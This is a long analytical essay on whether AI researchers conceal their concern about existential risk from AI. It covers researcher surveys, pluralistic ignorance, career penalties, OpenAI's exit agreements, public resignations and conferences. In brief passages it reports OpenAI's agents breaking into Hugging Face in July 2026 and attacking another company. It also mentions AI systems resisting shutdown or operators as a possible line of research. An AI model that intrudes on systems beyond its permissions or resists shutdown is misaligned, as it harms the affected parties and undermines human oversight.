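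An average can also hide errors that cancel out. If 35 per cent of respondents had chosen the 20–40 range on AGI and the rest had chosen 60–80, the average would still have been 56. More than a third of the field would have wrongly believed that most colleagues thought AGI unimportant, and they might be the people who never mention AGI.

The respondents may also not represent the field. The published figures cover 327 of the 6,323 people who met the survey's definition of an active author, or about 5 per cent. Americans made up 58 per cent of respondents, compared with 35 per cent of the members of the field's main association, and more people had heard of the survey through Twitter than by any other route. If people who care about AGI were more likely to respond, fewer than 58 per cent of the whole field agreed that it should be a priority, and the average guess was too high. Michael and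 colleagues reply that researchers form many of their impressions of one another on Twitter, so the answers are useful even if they over-represent its users.

Even a perfect measure of belief would not show who is willing to speak. Ruth might know that half her field would not call AI risk science fiction, but still eat lunch with two senior colleagues who do. The survey covered the whole field, whereas people decide what to say based on who is listening. Agreeing that AGI should be a priority is also a poor measure of fear, because the statement covers benefits as well as risks, so an enthusiast could endorse it.

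Four years ago, Michael and colleagues concluded that AGI was a known controversy, and that each side should stop taking its own position for granted. Nobody appears to have put such questions to a broad group of AI researchers in 2025 or 2026, although the technology and the public debate have changed greatly. *Introducing LEAP* presents a recent survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about one another's opinions. On average, 
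members predicted that 23 per cent of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. Because they were forecasting what colleagues will conclude later, we can't tell from this whether they misjudge one another now. The institute at first reported the figure as an ordinary probability of rapid progress, and corrected it after a critic objected.

Experimenters have produced pluralistic ignorance in groups of AI agents, whose private views they could set in advance. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 80 per cent of the agents in each group privately opposed a policy. After a group discussion, the opponents guessed on average that 42 to 66 per cent of the group agreed with them, depending on the model, and the model that conformed most gave the lowest guess. The agents went wrong by inferring private opinion from public behaviour, which is how pluralistic ignorance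 is supposed to arise in people. The experiment doesn't measure how often this happens in people. One of its figures must be wrong, because the model with an average guess of 42 per cent supposedly had almost no agents who guessed below half.

### Overestimating concern

Members of the AI safety community can also misjudge what their colleagues believe. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports two surveys from 2024, one of about 250 effective altruists and one of about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Both groups gave their own opinions and then said what they thought their community believed.

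The effective altruists rated work on AI and other existential risks 3.84 on average on a five-point scale of how promising a cause is, but they expected their community to rate it 4.43. Most of them considered AI risk a "somewhat promising" cause and assumed that the others would call it "very promising". Only about a quarter agreed that effective altruism should focus mainly on causes affecting the long-term future, while their guesses about the community implied that more than 40 per cent would agree.

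This is the reverse of the error that would make people hide their fear of AI. An effective altruist who prefers to work on malaria, or who thinks the case for AI risk is exaggerated, may feel more alone than she is. AE Studio noticed that the best-funded causes match members' guesses about the community's views better than their actual views, and suggested that people were mistaking major funders' views for the community's.

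The gap may be smaller than it seems. AE Studio recruited almost everyone through posts on two online forums, and the survey of effective altruists excluded people who worked on technical alignment, while the guesses were about the whole community, including those people. Leaving them out must have lowered the actual rating. But even if all of them had given AI risk the top mark, they would have to make up about half of the community to close the gap, so their absence probably explains only part of it.

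The alignment researchers were good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found promising, but worse at predicting their opinions about the future. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought most of their colleagues did. They also expected their colleagues to see safety work and work on more capable AI as incompatible, which the colleagues generally did not. Perhaps researchers learn about one another's technical tastes from papers and hiring, but have to infer their other views from the most vocal people.

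### Five per cent and three per cent

Many more surveys have measured how concerned AI researchers themselves are about the danger. These provide only half of the comparison, because they don't measure how concerned researchers think their colleagues are. They have also produced two prominent figures that seem to conflict.

The larger number, a median of 5 per cent, comes from the surveys that Katja Grace leads at AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences. They were asked about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Between 38 and 51 per cent gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, depending on how the question was worded.

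The smaller number comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?*, for which O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Only 3 per cent named an existential risk. Karanam, who had read and classified the answers herself, took this as a sign in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they are not concerned about it.

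Her conclusion does not follow from the question. A homeowner asked what worries her most about her house may well say damp, although she also insures it against fire. Likewise, a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and name misinformation as her main worry because she can see it happening already. If every researcher did this, the median in the first survey would be 5 per cent, and nobody in the second would name extinction as their chief concern.

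The answers were also spread across many concerns. Malicious use of AI came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse with 9.9 per cent and misinformation with 8.8 per cent. Karanam's reasoning would also imply that nine researchers in ten are unconcerned about malicious use. In addition to the 3 per cent, 4 per cent of answers were about aligning or controlling AI and 1 per cent were about humans losing their power to act. Many people would count both as part of the same danger. The three categories together come to at most 8.4 per cent, because some answers fell into more than one. Karanam herself cautioned that the 3 per cent figure is incomplete, because a larger group worried about control.

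The worries rank in much the same order in AI Impacts' own survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, describes the latest edition, published in September 2026. Asked about scenarios over the next thirty years, 83 per cent of researchers said that AI helping to spread false information warranted substantial or extreme concern, and 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In both surveys, then, most researchers worry more about other things, though in AI Impacts' survey many still give the worst outcomes a considerable probability.

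A small poll from October 2026 shows the same combination within a single group. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 64 per cent found this very or somewhat plausible. Most of the same people thought the main dangers came from how humans would use AI.

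Both ways of asking influence the answers. People tend to answer an open question with whatever is already on their mind, and few bring up an unlikely event decades away. A direct question about extinction introduces the idea to people who may never have considered it and prompts them to give a number.

### People who decline to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take a survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some questions, respondents had to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van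 Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

If many sceptics refused for Dietterich's reasons, the published figures overstate the field's concern. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, which could make sceptics suspicious of the survey before they opened it. But people also skip surveys for more ordinary reasons. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work.

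Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and pointed out that she had herself written a long critique of the arguments for it. Grace and colleagues also checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely to take part. This check can show that, say, students answered more readily than professors, but it is less useful for finding out whether the sceptics in each group stayed away, since nobody knows the opinions of people who didn't answer.

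The latest edition has the same weakness. As Portfolio reports, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 5 to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because these companies now publish less in the journals and conferences that supplied the addresses.

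Researchers really do disagree widely, which the median doesn't show. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of researchers answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. So a worried researcher who assumes that most of her colleagues are less worried will often be right.

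Wording matters even when two statements seem to measure the same attitude. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, received answers from 111 of the 1,090 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students he wrote to. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate such risks. The figures total 120 per cent, so if everyone responded to both statements, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. Someone can consistently believe that a danger is real and that other people exaggerate it. But a journalist could describe the profession as worried or divided, depending on which figure they reported.

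Field also found that almost two-thirds of respondents had never come across "instrumental convergence", or had only heard the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The people who knew least about such ideas were also the least concerned. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better. But low concern could instead be the cause, since people rarely read about a subject they think is silly, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from a single fellowship programme. Either way, people who have never considered the argument are not hiding concern about it from their colleagues.

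### Standards of evidence

About half of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey put the chance of extinction or something comparably bad at 10 per cent or more, yet most AI researchers work on other things. This may be because they don't believe the number firmly enough to act on it, rather than because they are hiding their fear or waiting for a sign that others share it.

Many scientists distrust long theoretical arguments with little direct data behind them. When filling in a survey, such a researcher may put the risk at 5 per cent because zero would seem arrogant and 50 absurd. She does not plan her career around that number and might give a quite different one the following week. The researchers in the Nordic poll who said too little is known to make an estimate were perhaps describing the same state of mind more openly. Dietterich, too, doubted that most people answering these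 surveys were analysing the risk carefully, and he wanted funders to pay for research into each risk and benefit.

AI Impacts' results give this explanation some support. In the December 2024 answers, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Yudkowsky pointed to a similar gap in the first survey, and eight years of progress in AI have not closed it. Because the forecasts differ by 56 years depending on the question, they are unlikely to be settled beliefs that researchers are concealing.

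Some of the inaction may also reflect disagreement about what to do. According to Portfolio, 72 per cent of researchers wanted more AI safety research. But when AI Impacts asked researchers which speed of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34 per cent chose a faster one, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. So a researcher who thinks the danger is real can have her own reasons for not joining a campaign to slow AI development.

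Pluralistic ignorance and demanding standards of evidence lead to different predictions. Someone who is hiding her concern should sound more worried in an anonymous survey than in public, and should speak more freely once she learns that her colleagues agree. Someone with demanding standards should say the same thing in both. Her colleagues' opinions would not change her mind much, but an experiment in which an AI system resisted its operators might. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of survey respondents what the others had said, then asking everyone a month later whether they had discussed the subject at work.

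A good reason to doubt a risk doesn't settle what to do about it. An engineer who finds a crack in an aircraft wing grounds the plane without waiting for proof that the crack is dangerous. On this view, a researcher who won't act until someone demonstrates the danger has confused the evidence she needs to believe in a risk with the evidence she needs to take precautions against it. She can reply that the engineer has at least seen a crack, and that people who took precautions against every disaster they could imagine would never fly. She and her critics disagree about whether the arguments for AI risk are more like the crack or the imagined disaster.

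Researchers can also learn their standards of evidence from their community. Reviewers who reject speculative papers teach their students what counts as serious, and a student may sincerely adopt that standard without ever examining it. A double standard would be one sign of this. If a researcher dismisses the risk of extinction for lack of data, but writes in her grant applications that her methods may one day cure cancer, the quality of the evidence probably doesn't explain why she treats the two claims differently. The same goes for a safety researcher who accepts a thought experiment as proof of danger but demands years of testing before accepting any reassurance.

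A researcher who was sincerely waiting for data should have become more worried in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the risk was no longer only hypothetical. We can't tell from the AI Impacts answers published in September whether researchers did become more worried, because they responded nineteen months before the intrusion.

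## Ridicule, careers and contracts in universities and AI companies

A researcher may know what her colleagues think and still keep quiet because speaking would hurt her professionally. A professional penalty is a loss of esteem, jobs, grants or equity (a stake in a company) that someone suffers for voicing a view, and that a better argument for the same view would not have prevented. Suppose Ruth submits a paper claiming that AI systems tend to resist being switched off, and reviewers reject it because she tested only one small model. She can test more models and try again. But if the reviewers would have rejected any paper on that subject, she has suffered a professional penalty.

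It is hard to tell from a single case whether reviewers object to a paper's argument or to its conclusion, because every paper has flaws that a hostile reviewer can point to. Comparing their reaction with how they treat an equally weak argument for a more welcome conclusion can help. If colleagues laugh when a researcher guesses that AI could end civilisation, but nod when someone guesses on as little evidence that it will double economic growth, weak evidence doesn't explain the difference.

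Expecting a penalty can also keep people quiet, even if the penalty would never have come. If a student says nothing because she expects colleagues to laugh at her, her testimony is good evidence of why she kept silent, but weaker evidence of how they would have reacted.

### Promises that failed

AI researchers had reason to distrust grand claims, which had damaged their field before. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a repeating cycle in which an apparent breakthrough leads researchers to predict rapid progress, governments and companies invest heavily, the systems disappoint, and funding falls away. In 1984, when the field was confident, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned of a backlash in which "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". Researchers call such a collapse an AI winter, and one came about five years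 later.

The AI boom of the 1980s was based on expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. When sales slumped, investors stopped funding start-ups, and some teams inside companies carried on under other names. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh saw no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which meant fewer opportunities for doctoral students and postdocs. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from its peak in 1986 until about 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

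So the people with the least security suffered most. Someone who was a doctoral student in 1990 could easily have been on a hiring committee in 2015, and might have had personal reasons to be uncomfortable with talk of superhuman machines.

Some of the field's accepted history may be folklore. *A brief history of AI* (2021), like many other accounts, counts two AI winters, the first in the 1970s. Haigh disputes the first in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, because the research community kept growing throughout that decade. According to Haigh, membership of the main professional group for AI in computing rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Governments did cut some budgets in those years, and Britain ended its support for AI at most universities. A field can gain members while some of its laboratories lose funding, but "two winters" makes the history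 sound more regular than it was. Haigh does not dispute the later collapse, which Communications of the ACM describes as a "two-decade slump".

Anyone who warns that AI may escape human control is assuming that somebody will build a machine at least as capable as a person. Researchers had promised their funders the same thing in the 1960s and again in the 1980s, so a listener who had learned to discount the promise would also discount the warning.

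This habit was sensible for a long time. A researcher who dismissed every prediction of imminent human-level AI between 1960 and 2010 would have been right every time. Mitchell points out that 2020 was supposed to be the year of the self-driving car. *A brief history of AI* also attributes some of the hype to researchers' own bad habits, including a failure to distinguish explanation from speculation. A field that wants to correct that failure has to be hard on speculation. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) still drew on the AI winters when advising language researchers on how to keep public expectations realistic.

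In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 article for New Scientist, the machine learning professor David Krueger wrote that he had assumed researchers must have good reasons not to worry about extinction. After ten years in the field, he concluded that their main reasons were "cultural and historical". He argued that after several failed cycles of hype, most of them had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. But historical reasons can also be good ones. If forecasters have been wrong for fifty years, that is evidence about their next forecast.

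However, the late arrival of capable machines is mostly evidence about timing, and little evidence about whether people could control them. The field had also erred in the other direction, by being too sceptical. By the 1980s AI textbooks had dropped neural networks, the loosely brain-inspired programs behind today's systems, and in 2009 a professor told a group of summer students, including Krueger, that neural networks didn't work. Three years later a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto won the leading image recognition competition by a wide margin. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who led the revival, had spent years on an unfashionable idea, but when outsiders began to warn about advanced AI in 2014, all three played down the danger.

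### Twenty-five interviews

The most direct recent evidence about penalties comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for which Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five came from start-ups, large technology firms and nonprofits. The interviews were mainly about a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build even better ones, at an increasing pace.

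All the company participants said that they and their colleagues regularly discussed such scenarios. One was impressed that the leaders raised the worries unprompted and encouraged staff to think about them. A doctoral student, by contrast, said that anyone who raises these ideas in academic circles risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the ideas circulate freely in Silicon Valley. A professor said that academics tend to think someone who isn't criticising doesn't know enough.

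Another doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem. If so, many of them are silent for a reason other than ridicule. Field's earlier survey also suggested this.

One participant said that in a university "you can't talk about this" or "we'll, lose funding or something". The speaker worked at a frontier company, not a university, and named no grant or funder. The remark could be a memory of graduate school or something friends had said. Field and colleagues report no academic who had lost a grant or a job, so the interviews are evidence that some people fear ridicule, but only second-hand evidence that anyone fears for their funding.

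They also offer slight evidence that doubt is penalised. One company researcher found it ironic that academics seemed "less clued in" than politicians or the general public. A sceptical professor who hopes to move to that company, or to send her students there, has a reason not to say so.

The sample cannot show how common any of this is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about 14 per cent agreed. The other 157 may include people who were too nervous to discuss the subject or found it too silly. The interviewers found seven participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on related topics. The remaining ten came through professional connections and other participants, whom the interviewers had asked to suggest people who might disagree with them. Some of the connections came from MATS, a training programme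 for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

The interviewers had standard questions about whether colleagues talked about the subject and whether they were worried or excited, but none about whether anyone had suffered for raising it. The student's "crackpot" remark is more believable because no standard question led to it. But nobody can tell how many of the other eight academics would have agreed.

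Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and nobody else checked whether they would find the same ones. The team used Claude to count who held which position. Claude is an AI model made by Anthropic, whose staff were among those interviewed. Readers can judge the quotations for themselves, so these limitations matter more for the claim that companies and universities differ, which is based on seven people from companies and nine from universities.

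Even if the difference is real, fear of ridicule may not be the cause. A former company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen how fast the systems improved and had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. They may talk about an intelligence explosion because they have better evidence for it. The more sceptical participants pointed out that companies answer to investors and have a reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. The student's "crackpot" remark was also about an unusually strong claim. An academic who says only that powerful AI systems could be hard to control might be taken more seriously.

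### Krueger, Bengio and the sceptics

Krueger supervised the interviews, so his recollections don't independently confirm them. But his recollections are much more detailed and go back further. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that for most of his time in the field, people treated extinction as a "taboo topic" and researchers feared that discussing it would hurt their careers.

Krueger was already worried about AI when he joined the University of Montreal as a master's student in 2013. In his memoir *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls thinking that the experts might have good reasons for calm, be looking forward to humanity's replacement, or not have thought about it. He found that most of them had not really thought about it. He kept a low profile at first, unsure how people would react. Then a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger replied that it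 would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

A sceptic can fairly say that this was not a professional penalty. Krueger had made an extraordinary claim in one sentence, and his friends would probably have stared at anyone who said physics was about to destroy the earth. He tried to explain himself afterwards, but thinks they still considered him mad.

A later episode looks even less like a taboo, because a famous professor spent a good deal of time on a student's objection. After Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set off a wave of press coverage, Bengio, then one of Krueger's supervisors, sent the research group a radio interview in which he had played down the danger. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Bengio also argued in person that whales have bigger brains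 than humans and are not superintelligent, which may have been a poor argument.

Krueger says that virtually everyone he talked to in those years mocked him openly, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering. By about 2016 people were more polite. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that was cool and start describing some work on computer vision.

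None of this ended his career. He became a professor in Montreal and initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Hinton and Bengio signed. His success is some evidence against the idea that voicing concern ended careers, but students who kept quiet or chose another field would not have written a memoir like his, so their experiences are missing. Krueger is also campaigning for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI, which gives him a reason to emphasize that experts were afraid to speak, since their fear helps explain why they didn't raise the alarm earlier. The old email he reproduces is the strongest evidence in his account because it doesn't depend on his memory.

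In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio explained in 2023 why he had paid so little attention to these risks. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the subject and followed the argument without feeling that it had anything to do with his own work. He describes himself as "looking the other way". He argues that researchers who have built careers on doing something useful find it painful to think that their work may be destructive, and will reach for reassuring arguments. In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he compared discovering this about your work to learning that you had been building a bomb.

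Bengio had his good opinion of himself to protect, which differs from fear of ridicule because it does not depend on colleagues being present. He was already one of the most respected people in the field, and his essay does not mention anxiety about jobs or grants.

He also gives an ordinary reason, which is that human-level AI seemed decades or even centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them, and it seemed difficult to design safety measures for machines that nobody yet knew how to build. He first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its mistakes, but within a month or two he was impressed. He eventually revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. His behaviour fits someone persuaded by evidence, although concern was also becoming more respectable in the same months.

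Sceptics object to psychological explanations like Bengio's for good reason. LeCun, who had invested as much of his life in the field as Bengio, replied in 2023 that nobody yet had even a basic design for an AI as clever as a dog, and that discussing how to make superhuman AI safe was premature. One could say that LeCun was protecting his self-image, or equally that Bengio enjoyed his new role as a prophet, but neither claim would be evidence of how close anyone was to building superhuman AI. Bengio partly accepts this objection. He thinks biases probably still affect his own judgement, and asks people with strong opinions on either side to examine the feelings behind them.

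Bengio writes in his essay that ridiculing other people's views as science fiction is incompatible with an open mind. According to Krueger, Bengio himself used to say that people who worried about AI "read too much science fiction". If a senior professor says that to his research group, the students learn that they risk ridicule by disagreeing, even if he doesn't intend that.

### Critics with other concerns

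Universities may also penalise researchers who criticise AI for reasons other than extinction risk. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026), three graduate students at American universities, describe feeling like outsiders in computer science because they worried about surveillance, military uses and systems that fail minorities.

Raman and colleagues recorded 16 hours of conversation over six months, looked for common themes and wrote up three episodes in a single collective voice. In one episode, they describe starting their graduate degrees intending to improve AI systems, then asking whether the results would help governments oppress people. Established researchers encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the same tools. Some warned them about becoming merely the "ethics person" in their area, because colleagues might then overlook their technical skills. Raman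 and colleagues wanted advice on resisting the field's priorities without seeming naive, but mostly didn't get it.

This is close to the experience of Krueger and of the student who feared looking like a crackpot. The critics lost esteem, or expected to, for asking what the research was for. Krueger and the three graduate students were worried about completely different harms, so fear of seeming frightened is probably not the main reason. Computer scientists may give more credit for building things than for asking about their consequences. Reviewers know how to measure a thesis that makes a model faster, but not one that asks whether anyone should build it.

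The evidence is thin, however. Raman and colleagues chose the episodes that best illustrated their themes, and they write in a collective voice, so readers can't tell who experienced what. They report no lost job or grant. They also say that the advice came from people who cared about them, and it may have been accurate. A mentor who warns a student that hiring committees undervalue ethics work is describing a penalty that the committees impose, but she may help to keep it going if enough students take her advice and the committees never see a good candidate who does such work.

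In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or take her name off it. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving files out of the company. Google said the paper ignored relevant research, which would be an ordinary academic criticism. But companies don't usually part with a team leader over a criticism like that, and the paper criticised a technology that Google's business was coming to depend on.

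Researchers could test whether hiring committees dislike talk of extinction in particular or critics in general. They could send committees the same invented CV with different thesis topics, such as loss of control over AI, racial bias in medical software, and faster training methods. If only the CV on loss of control did badly, committees would be penalising concern about long-horizon risks. If the CV on racial bias did equally badly, they would be penalising anyone who studies the technology's consequences.

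### Open talk inside companies

Inside frontier AI companies, people can discuss catastrophe without embarrassment. According to TIME, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, would tell job applicants how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive and what risks it posed, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief operating officer, said her conversations with him made her worry about her children's future, but she took the job.

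Self-selection explains some of this openness. In a hypothetical pool of a hundred qualified researchers, thirty think AGI is too dangerous to build, forty think it is a fantasy, and thirty think it is coming and that careful people should build it. A company that recruits mostly from the last group will be full of employees who discuss the danger freely, without having changed anyone's mind. In interviews, some company researchers told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies.

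Freedom to discuss a danger is also different from freedom to object to an employer's plans. Saying that AI could kill everyone may be awkward at a university but is unremarkable at an AI company, where the awkward thing to say is that the company should stop or that its own products are making the danger worse. Testing whether a company penalises concern would mean looking at what happens to people who say those things.

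Money also makes it harder for people at AI companies to argue for a pause in development. Suppose an engineer holds equity worth $2 million that she cannot yet sell, and a year's pause would halve the company's value. If she argues for the pause and wins, she loses $1 million. She would lose the same amount if somebody else had made the argument, so the loss is not a professional penalty. But it gives her, and everyone she would have to persuade, a reason to find the case for pausing weak.

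Loyalty has a similar effect. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days. Many presumably admired him or thought the board had behaved badly. They were also waiting for a planned share sale that his dismissal put at risk. An employee with doubts would have had to refuse to sign while almost everyone around her signed.

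The most respectable reason to carry on is that a rival would be worse. A safety researcher may believe that if she leaves, someone less careful will replace her, and that if her company stops, a reckless competitor will take the lead. Both could be true. A company that drops out also loses access to the most capable models, which its safety researchers most need to study, and much of its influence over government decisions.

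The problem with the argument that "a rival would be worse" is that employees at every company can make it. If the staff of three companies each believe that theirs is the most careful, at least two groups are wrong, but all three have the same reason to hurry. Krueger told the Canadian committee that people make this argument about countries too, when they say that China will build superintelligent AI if the United States does not. He thinks both countries could be stopped, since only a few firms can make the chips that advanced AI requires. Whether someone sees the argument as an excuse or as a sound reason to stay in the race therefore depends partly on a factual question, whether an enforceable agreement is possible.

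Concern inside companies sometimes changes what they do. OpenAI, for example, paused part of its training in the summer of 2026, after its own agents had attacked another company. Because the pause followed an attack, it is poor evidence that years of frank discussion would have been enough to bring one about.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest case of a company threatening a financial penalty for criticism became public in May 2024. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, risked losing their vested equity, which they had already earned. For many people at OpenAI, this equity was worth far more than their salary.

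Companies often offer departing staff extra money for a promise not to criticise them. Employees who refuse usually lose only the extra money, but at OpenAI they risked losing what they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign, though he believed that refusing meant giving up equity worth at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Few people could be expected to do the same, and those who signed could not explain why they stayed silent.

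The day after the first report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. Vox then published documents that gave the company similar powers, some of which he had signed. He had approved the terms by signing, but a chief executive may not read every provision, so his signature does not prove that he understood them. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and it released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

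This was a professional penalty in the full sense, because a careful, accurate criticism would have broken the agreement just as a careless one would. But it was not aimed at concern about AI risk in particular, since a complaint about a bad manager would also have broken it. OpenAI may have wanted only to avoid bad publicity, and its lawyers may have copied an aggressive clause without thinking about safety.

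The secrecy rule probably did as much damage as the threat. Current employees, journalists and officials could see that people left OpenAI without criticising it. Without knowing about the agreement, they could reasonably assume that the leavers were satisfied, and a worried employee might have concluded that she was the only one. Pluralistic ignorance usually arises because people misread their colleagues' behaviour, but here the company had secretly paid former employees for the silence that misled others.

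OpenAI says it never carried out the threat, so nobody knows how many people the threat silenced. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that some of Anthropic's severance agreements had contained a promise not to criticise the company too. He said Anthropic would not enforce it against people with safety concerns. Both episodes strengthened calls for legal protection for whistleblowers.

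### Resigning in public

Public resignations can help show whether employment kept people quiet, because resigning changes an employee's reasons for silence overnight while the evidence about AI stays mostly the same. Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling AI systems much smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He had known about both problems while he worked there but had not described them publicly, as one would expect if his employment restrained him.

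He joined Anthropic the same month, so his criticism evidently didn't make him unemployable. He had criticized one company rather than the building of advanced AI, and Anthropic may have welcomed the criticism.

Other departures are harder to interpret. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024, partly because he wanted more freedom to publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading company was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. If he was right, this belief was normal inside OpenAI but had not made the company ready. Steven Adler, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in November 2024 and announced two months later that he was terrified by the pace of AI development.

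The resignations of 2026 had more varied causes. In February Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, published a letter saying the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and other connected crises. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, but did not accuse the company of anything specific. In the same week Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to show advertisements in ChatGPT, not over the risk of extinction. She worried that the company would exploit what users had confided to the chatbot. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, did warn about extinction.

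A list of such departures can't measure alarm inside the companies, though journalists sometimes present it that way. Frontier companies employ thousands of people, and most who leave make no public statement. A worried employee may stay to influence the work or for the money, or may leave quietly for a start-up. Someone who leaves in protest also has new incentives, since journalists want to interview her and sympathetic organisations may want to hire her.

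The effect of a resignation on the remaining staff is also uncertain. It removes a critic from the meetings where managers decide what to build, and leaves a staff with more uniform views. But Asch's subjects gave in to the majority less readily when their ally had left the room than when he had joined the majority. If employees at AI companies react similarly, a safety researcher who resigns may discourage her colleagues less than one who stays and gradually stops objecting.

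## Conferences and invitation-only meetings

AI researchers from rival companies and distant universities meet mainly at conferences, where they learn which opinions they can voice outside their own workplace. Organisers influence this greatly through the papers and speakers they choose. In machine learning, a paper at a leading conference counts for roughly as much as a journal article does in other sciences, so a student who wants a job will avoid writing about losing control of AI if reviewers reject papers on it. A workshop on the subject would let her list such a paper on her CV like any other.

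People at a conference also hear what respected colleagues are willing to say aloud. Suppose Ruth is in a hall with 500 others when a famous professor jokes that worrying about AI is science fiction, and everyone laughs. She learns what the professor thinks, and that everyone else heard the laughter too. If he had said he was worried and the audience had applauded, she could have quoted him to colleagues at lunch without defending the opinion as her own.

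Conferences also bring allies together. Someone who is the only worried person in her department may meet ten others in three days and go home with collaborators. Asch found that a single ally greatly reduced conformity. But when most people at a meeting share the same worry, a doubter may find it as hard to speak there as the worried researcher does in her department.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

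In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. He asked it to respond to fears about losing control of intelligent machines, and to separate "myths and potential realities". The AAAI lists 25 panel members, 19 of whom met in February 2009, after months of emails and calls, at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975.

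The panel's members were leading AI researchers. The AAAI's description of the panel's task mentions the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the idea of a technological "singularity". Vinge was not a member, and neither were Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

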